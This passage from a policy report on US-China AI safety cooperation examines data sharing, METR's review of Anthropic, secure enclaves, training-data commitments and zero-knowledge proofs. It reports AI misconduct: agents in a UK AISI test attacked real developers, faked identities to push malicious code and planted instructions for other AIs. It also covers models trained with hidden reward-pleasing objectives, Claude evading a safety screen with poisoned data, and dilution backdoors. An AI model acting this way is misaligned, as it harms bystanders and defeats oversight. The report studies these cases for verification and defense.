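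Hawks also fear that Beijing will offer safety measures in return for chips. So far Washington has not linked the two. It issued restrictions on renting advanced chips abroad three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The restrictions took effect on the day of the meeting, which went ahead on friendly terms. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the restrictions to test the détente. A confirmed November session of the AI dialogue would have been better evidence that safety talks can survive the restrictions.

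## How much protected data safety work needs

Supporters of common rules, of guarding data and of a narrow channel disagree partly about how much protected data safety work needs. Rivalry gets in the way much less if testers can do most of the work with information that no government minds sharing, but if they need companies' internal records or the models themselves, governments have to trade safety against secrecy. The amount needed depends on the task. Joint research on testing methods needs few secrets, while judging how quickly one company's AI is advancing has needed a great many.

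### Joint research between rivals

In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues asked which parts of technical safety research rival states could do together. They considered four areas where people had proposed or begun cooperation. Verification research develops ways to check claims, for example about how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are methods of testing models.

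They judged each area against four risks. Cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, or expose other national secrets. For example, researchers estimating how much damage an AI hacker could do may need to know the weak points of a country's networks. A hostile partner might also use the project to cause harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

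| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival gains more | Other secrets exposed | Chance to cause harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

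Protocols score lowest because the two sides only write down what both already know, and no one needs access to a model. Governments can leave out any subject that requires secret knowledge. For example, they could agree on standards for protecting model weights from theft while each keeps its own security measures secret, as countries already do with encryption standards. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour themselves, though they consider Chinese misuse of the process the exception.

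Verification research is nearly as safe. Confirming how much computing a training run used doesn't improve the model, and the two sides can agree in advance which facts to check. The risk rating is slightly higher for exposing secrets, because designing a device to check AI chips may take detailed knowledge of the chips. It is also higher for sabotage, because a partner could build in a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

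Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A partner could use a computer cluster meant for safety experiments to build something harmful, although the others would be more likely to notice on a shared machine than on a private one. Building on existing national facilities might also reveal how those facilities work. Software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably doesn't have this problem.

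The danger of an evaluation depends mostly on its subject. Testing whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons takes specialist knowledge that governments protect, whereas testing whether it produces false or biased content does not. A test for a dangerous ability doesn't directly improve the model, but it lets anyone trying to build that ability track their progress, and a rival could reuse the techniques for drawing the ability out. Joint testing can also give a rival access to the model itself, though Bucknall and colleagues think the rival would be unlikely to misuse that access without anyone noticing.

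They conclude that verification and protocols are the easiest areas for rivals, but they don't advise governments to avoid the other two.

### Limits of the ratings

These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers and are not based on measurement. None of the 22 listed a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so officials in Beijing might rate the same projects differently. Only three of the 16 ratings are moderate, and the rest are lower, so the ranking depends on fairly small differences.

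Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure benefits. Protocols are safe because they contain only shared knowledge, which also limits how much either side can learn from them. In the earlier game, the competitive loss *c* is small, but the value *v* of what each side receives may be small too. A common incident form still has some value if somebody sends reports, because it makes later reports easier to compare.

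The ratings also apply to research on methods, and using a method may require far more protected data than inventing it. American and Chinese engineers could jointly design a way to count the chips in a data centre and publish the whole design, but their governments might then refuse to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

Academic collaboration offers some evidence that scientists can work together without sharing many secrets. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it still held that position in 2022, when the data end. However, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, and the work professors can publish is probably the least sensitive.

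A more serious objection is that AI companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the independent evaluation group METR, argues this in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks the field most needs new evidence about whether people could lose control of AI, and that checking companies' existing statements is less urgent.

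Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates her point. One of the main claims on its contents page is that the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from a certain kind of hidden misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions). No inspector could settle that claim with a yes or no. An inspector could confirm that Anthropic ran a particular test on a particular model, but experts would still have to judge how strongly the result supported the claim. Verification may therefore be the easiest thing for rivals to work on and still cover only a small part of what they want to know.

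### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its risk reports and has shown METR a fuller one. METR's reviews are therefore unusually direct evidence of what outsiders miss.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but removed nothing,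 so the public learned METR's verdict on the monitoring even without the examples.

In November, METR looked at whether AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research, provided AI is plausibly the cause.

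The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed on whether AI might already have doubled the speed of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two still seemed plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

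After reading the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra notes that, in the week of the review, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A foreign ministry that had read only the public report in August would have thought the threshold was further off than METR did.

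METR published a longer investigation on the same day as the review. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing data and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

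Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but the reason is credible. Evidence of how a company uses AI to speed up its research also shows other developers how to do the same, so the safety data on this subject consists largely of trade secrets.

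It is harder to say how much the private data improved the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. He says the latest internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But Lorica reports that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The choice of analysis therefore affected this measure more than the extra models did. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

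The private data may matter more for forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so other governments can't check the reasoning behind the published conclusion.

However, Cotra, who did not work on the investigation or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also says that redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The need for protected data probably depends largely on how closely a subject overlaps with trade secrets. For example, a company can describe how it supervises its agents without explaining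 how it trains better ones.

But in all these cases, somebody with private access had done the work first. Cotra could judge from the public version because her colleagues had spent 11 weeks inside the company. Private access also let METR criticise Anthropic's case more effectively. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February, used extra non-public material and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

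One evaluator with deep access may therefore be enough for many readers, if they trust it. Britain might accept METR's verdict, but the Chinese government would have to rely on a Californian non-profit whose evidence an American company had redacted. Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough evidence that outside scientists need only trust them not to lie and can judge the rest for themselves. Officials in Beijing might doubt even the evaluator's honesty, so they would need to see more evidence than an ally would, and Anthropic has more reason to withhold it from them.

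Sharing the evidence only with friendly companies would not be simple either. Cotra says that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, because legal and social obstacles make private exchanges very hard. A detailed publication would help American companies copy a good safety practice, but Chinese companies could read it too.

### Outputs, internals and training data

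Testers of a single model face a problem similar to the one METR faced in studying a company's records, since a developer may let them see only the model's answers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of pleasing the system that scored its answers during training, even where that system rewarded bad answers. Then they asked four teams that didn't know the aim to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all of them found it. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed.

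This is discouraging for rivals, because weights and training data are what developers least want to hand over. But the experiment covered only one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how well a team would have done with the weights alone.

Training data may be less safe than it looks. In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, October 2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a safety screen, and let Claude practise against the screen. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play.

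A foreign inspector who ran the same screen would have approved the data. Inspectors could make this trick harder by keeping their screen secret, so that nobody could test data against it beforehand. But they would then be hiding their methods from a developer while asking it to reveal its data, and a rival is unlikely to accept that unless the same terms apply to both sides.

To find some backdoors, an inspector would also need to know a developer's full data mixture, which is one of the developer's most valuable secrets. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself could create a hidden backdoor once someone added clean, contrasting data. An inspector who tested the poisoned data by itself might see nothing wrong. Both sets of researchers used small models, so it is uncertain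 how easily anyone could do the same to a frontier model.

Training data probably helps an auditor most when nobody has tried to disguise anything in it, as when a company is looking for its own mistakes. A government that suspects foreign sabotage can't assume this. Reading the data would take a lot of resources and provide only weak assurance, and the government would do better to use its bargaining power to get access to the finished model. It already has that access for open-weight Chinese models.

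### What other countries needed to know about a British accident

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which AI agents, running on seven models, made 122 attempts to solve a hacking challenge. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 attempts, agents went beyond the challenge and took action against real people and organisations.

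Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 attempts and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In October, AISI reported that it had replayed the scenario and that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

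Suppose the Kenyan government wanted to protect its own software from such an agent. This is roughly what it would need:

| Information | Who has it | Secret? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the agents attacked and what stopped them | Everyone | No |
| Which models did it, and under what conditions | Everyone | No |
| The targeted project, fake accounts and malicious files | AISI, GitHub and the people affected | At first |
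| Full transcripts, to look for other tricks | AISI and Anthropic | Mostly |
| How often the models do this in ordinary use | The developers, if anyone | Yes |
| The model, to run local tests | Organisations that Anthropic invites | Restricted |
| What in its training caused the behaviour | Anthropic, if anyone | Yes |

The published information covers most of what Kenya needs for its defence. AISI's account explains that the agent used false identities, sent people harmful files and planted instructions for other AI systems to follow. It also describes two responses that worked against the agent. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in an isolated environment. Kenya can teach its programmers to do both without seeing anything from Anthropic.

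If the attack had succeeded, everyone who used the software would have needed to know the project's name within hours, long before a public report. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others who were affected. Such a name needs to stay secret only until people have removed the danger, and governments could share this kind of warning through an incident channel.

Kenya would need more protected information to decide whether its banks should use Mythos 5. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model only by invitation. The best evidence would come from the developer's records of how the model behaves, though even the developer may not know what those records contain.

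Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a safety investigation that grew from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. In July the company searched the first set and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. It did not discover a fourth, from January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then ran the larger search, in which an automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

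No foreign inspector could repeat that search by hand. One person reading a flagged transcript every minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years. Kenya would do better to ask for the number of incidents and a description of the search, or to rely on an evaluator who can run its own search at the company. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts for this purpose, including some from outside the period of the four incidents. The company found the fourth case while preparing for an outside review, which is also a good argument for such reviews.

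Anthropic needs to know what in training caused the behaviour so that it can repair the model. Kenya has little use for this information because it can't retrain the model without the weights.

If the agent had attacked a Chinese project, China, unlike Kenya, would have needed to know whether British testers had told it to. Bucknall and colleagues' fourth risk covers partners who cause harm on purpose, but a rival can easily mistake an accident for sabotage. AISI says that it never instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and that in some attempts a badly configured prompt made the agent believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. An ally would probably accept that explanation, but Beijing might ask to see the prompts and transcripts, which would also show it how Britain tests AI models for hacking.

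## Checking data and models without handing them over

Britain's dilemma over whether to show China its prompts is common in AI testing. Developers don't want to release their models' weights, and testers don't want to release their best questions, especially if those questions contain dangerous knowledge about weapons or hacking.

Ordinary testing over the internet protects the developer but not the tester, because the developer's computers receive the test questions as plain text. The developer may promise not to keep them, but questions also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester who has received a frontier model's weights so that the questions could stay secret.

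Engineers have four main ways to check a model or its data without a full handover:

| Method | What stays secret | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote testing: the owner runs an outsider's questions or code | The model and raw data, but not the questions | Ready and in use |
| Secure enclave: a sealed processor runs the test | Both the model and the questions | Prototype, tried on a commercial model |
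| Commitments: the developer seals its training records and inspectors check parts of them | In the tested version, nothing from the inspectors | Prototype on small models |
| Zero-knowledge proof: the developer proves a claim mathematically | The model, but not the questions | Prototype for answers and test scores, proposal for frontier training |

### Remote testing

The simplest kind of remote testing is black-box access, in which testers send a model questions and see only its answers. It works with the largest models and needs no new technology. Testers who want to study a company's internal data can instead send code to run on it.

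*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the French video site Dailymotion used software from OpenMined, a non-profit, to let outside researchers study its video recommendations. Dailymotion loaded data about the recommendations onto a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data to help them write their code. The researchers then submitted the code and explained what they wanted to find out. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data. The researchers found that the site didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. They never saw the underlying records, so neither side needed a long legal review.

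The laboratory in California could use this method to study misuse in the Shanghai developer's chats. It would send a program that counts each type of misuse and get back a table of totals. It would no longer have to trust the developer's counting, but it would still have to trust that the developer had loaded all the chats. Beers and Toner warn that owners could delete records before an audit or swap in a different model, and that OpenMined had not yet built protections against this.

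The owner can also refuse any question. Beers and Toner want laws that require companies to accept important research projects, but an American law would have little force in Shanghai.

Totals can reveal information about individuals. If an outsider asks how many users mentioned cancer, then asks again with one person left out, the difference shows whether that person did. Data owners can prevent this by adding a little random noise to each answer, a technique called differential privacy. But noise distorts small counts the most, which makes it harder to measure the most serious kinds of misuse because they are usually rare.

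### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs agreed code on data the processor's operator can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also computes a fingerprint of the enclave's software, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software. It then signs the fingerprint in a way that only a genuine chip can.

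Trask and colleagues use this to run a secret test on a secret model:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other privileges.
2. Both sides get the signed fingerprint and compare it with the one they expect. If the software is open source, either side can rebuild it and work out the correct fingerprint itself.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the tester uploads its questions, both through encrypted connections.
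4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side the two have agreed on.

The fourth step is awkward because the code may also contain trade secrets. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code, and a program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

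Google tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights it keeps private. AVERI, a non-profit auditor, supplied questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate secret test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time an enclave had protected both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's secret questions. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the British institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions.

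Google's trial fell short of the design in several ways. Rewriting the model's software with only open-source parts was too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders cannot reproduce Google's enclave operating system exactly, because Google builds it with private signing keys. Google's own service also signed and verified the fingerprints.

An enclave's guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against the user. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions, and AVERI had to trust that Google's uninspected code wouldn't copy them. AVERI knowingly accepted this risk, which is reasonable in a friendly audit, but a Chinese tester probably wouldn't accept it.

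The method needs little extra computing, under 5% according to a 2023 figure from Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. It's less clear how well the method scales, because Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many linked chips, and the links need protection too.

Enclaves might eventually cover training too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes the idea of keeping a model in enclaves from the start of its training, though protecting a finished model is easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special devices that could run secret tests at regular intervals during training. If developers don't know the test questions, they can't train a model to deliberately do badly on them or to behave safely only on them.

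An enclave shows that the agreed code ran on whatever the two sides uploaded. The developer could still upload a safer model than the one its customers use.

Encrypting a model doesn't exempt it from export law either. China's draft controls would apply to a restricted model in a foreign enclave, since the ministry has announced no exception for enclaves. A secret test of such a model might therefore have to run in China, on a machine that the foreign tester can't guard. A state with physical control of the machine could spend years trying to extract the chip's secrets, and the enclave's protection would fail if the state succeeded.

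### Commitments to training data

Some safety rules govern how developers train a model, for instance by requiring them to leave out certain material on pathogens. A developer who broke such a rule could later show inspectors a cleaned-up dataset.

A cryptographic commitment makes it harder for a developer to change a dataset undetected. The developer computes a fingerprint of every document, combines these into a single fingerprint for the whole dataset, and publishes it. The developer can later reveal one document and prove that it belongs to the set without revealing the others. If the developer changed a document after publishing the fingerprint, the fingerprints would no longer match.

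A commitment fixes what the developer claims to have used, but the developer may have trained on something else. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit sketched a system for checking whether developers follow rules on large training runs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) then developed ways to test a "Proof-of-Training-Data". The tests are meant partly for rival states, since countries that build AI for military use may not trust each other's claims.

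Their tests use checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers routinely save during training. The training between one checkpoint and the next is a segment. Inspectors do three things:

- **Fix the starting point.** The developer commits to the order of the data and to the random numbers that set the initial weights. Otherwise it could begin with a nearly finished model and pretend that permitted data had produced it.
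- **Look for fresh memories.** A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it hasn't seen. Inspectors take its average error on unseen text and subtract its error on a passage from the segment. If the result jumps from, say, 0.05 before the segment to 0.40 after it, the developer probably did train on that passage.
- **Rerun a few segments.** Inspectors retrain from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next. They have to allow for small differences, because the same training run on the same chips never gives exactly the same weights.

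The least demanding checks add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and they caught every attack then known from earlier research. But Choi and colleagues tested them only on GPT-2 and on models of up to 1 billion parameters, and they don't claim that the methods can withstand every future attack.

The protocol also requires inspectors to see the training data, code and weights, which rivals refuse to show each other. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol doesn't work when the developer can't know all the data beforehand. It therefore can't be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task and on which developers increasingly depend.

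### How many spot checks are enough

To rerun everything, a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it inspects put together, so its inspectors have to check segments at random.

If a share *p* of the segments breaks the rule and inspectors check *n* segments at random, the chance that they pick only clean ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Their chance of catching at least one bad segment is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This assumes that inspectors always recognise a bad segment when they check it and that there are far more segments than checks.

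| Share of segments that break the rule | Chance of catching one with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

If a training run has 10,000 segments, rerunning 300 of them in full would cost about 3% as much as the original training. For a $100 million run, that is $3 million, which a government could afford. But if a run has 100,000 segments and only one is bad, inspectors would have to rerun 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

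Spot checks suit rules about large quantities, such as a limit on total computing power or on the proportion of dual-use material, but they are a poor way to enforce a ban on particular content. If a dataset of a billion documents contained a thousand about making a virus more contagious, inspectors who read 300,000 documents at random would have only a 26% chance of finding even one of them.

The developer could also spread the harmful documents evenly, so that every segment contains a few. A rerun of any segment might then give almost the same weights as honest training. If *d* is the chance that a check recognises a bad segment, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. With every segment bad (*p* = 100%) and *d* at 0.01%, 300 checks have a 3% chance of catching the developer.

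To find small amounts of harmful data, inspectors would do better to search every committed document automatically, perhaps inside an enclave. But disguised data can pass the search's filter, as the stress test at Anthropic showed, so testing the finished model for the dangerous ability is probably a better use of their time.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the penalty. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. A 26% chance of losing its licence might stop a company, but the same chance of being caught might not stop a state that expects a decisive military advantage and faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

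The developer also must not know in advance which segments the inspectors will choose. Rivals can arrange this without trusting each other. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the choice. Neither side can steer the sum, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It also avoids the weakness of spot checks, which miss a small violation confined to one place. The developer encodes the whole computation so that a single false number changes the encoding almost everywhere.

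Many proof systems represent the computation as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is one million and the checker tests one of 2^64 possible points at random, a false polynomial has at most about one chance in 18 trillion of passing.

Proofs of which model wrote a reply have been slow to produce. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for producing them, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same test model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When it processes requests in batches, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, or 1,000 in about nine seconds.

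*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a model produced an entire reply. zkLLMPoT (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove its model's score on test questions chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it can't adapt the model to them.

| System | What it proves | Largest model tried | Cost of proving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
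| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a given text | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time |
| Sable | A whole reply, but without zero knowledge | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on an auditor's questions | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |

FlashProve requires a manageable amount of computation for a safety test. Proving 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 a little over two and a half hours. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors, without access to the weights. Proving every reply to the public would take far too much computation, but a company could prove one reply in every thousand for about 7% more GPU time, as long as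 it couldn't predict which replies the checker would choose.

Such proofs would fill a gap left by remote testing and enclaves. If a developer used the same commitment for a safety test and its public service, a tester could confirm that both ran on the same weights. Foreign testers could run this check on closed Chinese models that they query over the internet.

FlashProve has limits that matter for safety tests. Solberg, who built a competing system, points out that by default it checks only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. That may be enough for a multiple-choice question but not for a long answer about how to break into a network. A looser optional setting checks every token of a reply but would still accept a shortened one, so a developer could cut an answer off just before the harmful part and still have a valid proof.

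The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips round as they go, so developers have to convert the model first. FlashProve's converted model chose a different next token from the ordinary model 6.8% of the time on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Sable's did so about 14% of the time. A company that wanted its safety proofs to apply to its service would have to offer customers the converted model.

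None of the three systems hides the tester's questions from the developer. An auditor using zkLLMPoT would therefore need new questions for every audit, which is expensive if specialists in biology or hacking have to write them. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, so they can leak a closed model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to do so.

Faster methods check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof. Each proof includes some of the model's weights, so the method suits open models better than closed ones. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports sampled proofs of individual layers for a 70-billion-parameter model, though from a single run. Like other spot checks,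 sampling layers can miss an alteration. If someone alters one of 80 layers and the checker picks eight, the checker has a 10% chance of noticing.

### Proving how a model was trained

Proving a whole training run is much harder. Liang and colleagues mention a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. Their own zkLLMPoT avoids the problem by proving what the finished model can do rather than how the developer trained it.

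*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (June 2026), proposes a way to avoid the computation needed to prove a whole training run in zero knowledge, which an earlier estimate put at about 500,000 times that of the training itself. Before training, the developer commits to its data, initial weights and training procedure. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, and devices on the cables between machines record fingerprints of the data that passes through. An auditor then picks training steps at random, and the developer recomputes them and proves in zero knowledge that they match all the fingerprints.

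The devices on the cables matter because the developer produces all the other evidence itself. Without an independent record of the traffic, the developer could invent a consistent history of a training run that never took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the proofs. Most of that would come from making the chips give identical results every time. They think a working demonstration is about three years away and list 13 unsolved problems. Nobody has yet tested the complete system.

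The first version also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, such as China's DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only part of their network for each token. A treaty that relied on this version would therefore miss the designs that leading Chinese developers have favoured. The auditor also checks only a sample of steps, so a developer who broke the rules in very few of them would probably escape detection.

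### Trusting the checker

Even a technically sound checker is of little use if one side suspects the other of hiding a backdoor in it. Bucknall and colleagues raised the same risk about joint projects. How hard it is to rule out a backdoor depends on the method.

Chips are the main problem for enclaves. Google's trial used processors from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies. A Chinese developer would have to believe that neither company had kept a copy of the chips' secrets and that the US government could not order them to help. American testers would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a purpose-built chip for verification to take six to ten years. A design open to everyone would take longer because countries would first have to agree on it.

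The two sides could run the same test on an American and a Chinese machine. Matching results would be misleading only if both machines had given the same false answer. But each machine would hold the model and the test questions, so a flaw in either machine could expose them, making a leak more likely than with a single machine.

**Software** is easier to deal with in a zero-knowledge proof, because each side can write and run the program it relies on. The developer relies on the program that produces the proof to protect its secrets, and the checker relies on the program that verifies the proof for confidence in the result. Anthropic has published FlashProve's specification and two programs that verify its proofs. A Chinese ministry could write a third and run it on Chinese computers. The two sides would have to share only the mathematics, which experts in both countries can study.

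That shared part could still contain flaws. Some proof systems, including the one in *Seal, Then Sample*, require someone to generate a set of numbers from a secret and then destroy the secret. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Rivals could generate the numbers jointly, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent this, or choose a system such as FlashProve that doesn't need the secret.

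Honest mistakes are also possible. Claude helped build FlashProve, and because an AI's design choices can be hard to audit, the team had a computer check proofs of the system's main guarantees. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the computer-checked version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. A rival government would probably want its own experts to do this, which would take some months but wouldn't require secret information.

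**Devices inside a rival's data centre** are the most sensitive. The host might suspect that a box on its network cables copies the weights as well as recording fingerprints. If the host built the box, the inspecting side might suspect that the fingerprints were false.

One remedy is for the inspecting side to bring ten identical boxes. The host installs one at random and takes the other nine apart. If the inspectors have rigged one box, there is a nine-in-ten chance that the host will take it apart instead of installing it. If they have rigged all ten, the host is certain to examine a rigged one. This works only if engineers can find the flaw by taking the box apart, which is much harder when the flaw is inside a chip.

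Inspectors also have to know where to put the boxes. A developer could give perfect proofs for its declared training run while training a second model in an undeclared data centre. Governments would need other evidence to find that data centre, such as electricity use, chip sales or satellite images.

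## How rivals have shared data and standards in other technologies

Finding a hidden data centre resembles a Cold War problem. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to monitor the other's underground nuclear explosions, but neither would let the other examine its weapons. They partly solved this by measuring the explosions from outside.

Rivals have also exchanged weather readings, flu viruses, security certificates and technical standards for radio signals. These arrangements have mostly lasted where four conditions held:

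- each side needed something the other had;
- the shared material had little military value;
- whoever received it could check it cheaply;
- contributors got something in return.

The conditions come from comparing six well-known cases with hindsight, so they are only a rough guide to what might work for AI.

A country may also share a safety technology without asking for anything in return. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. In terms of the earlier game, the safety benefit *s* was larger than the competitive loss *c*. Few AI safety techniques can probably be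 separated so easily from the technology they protect.

### Weather observations

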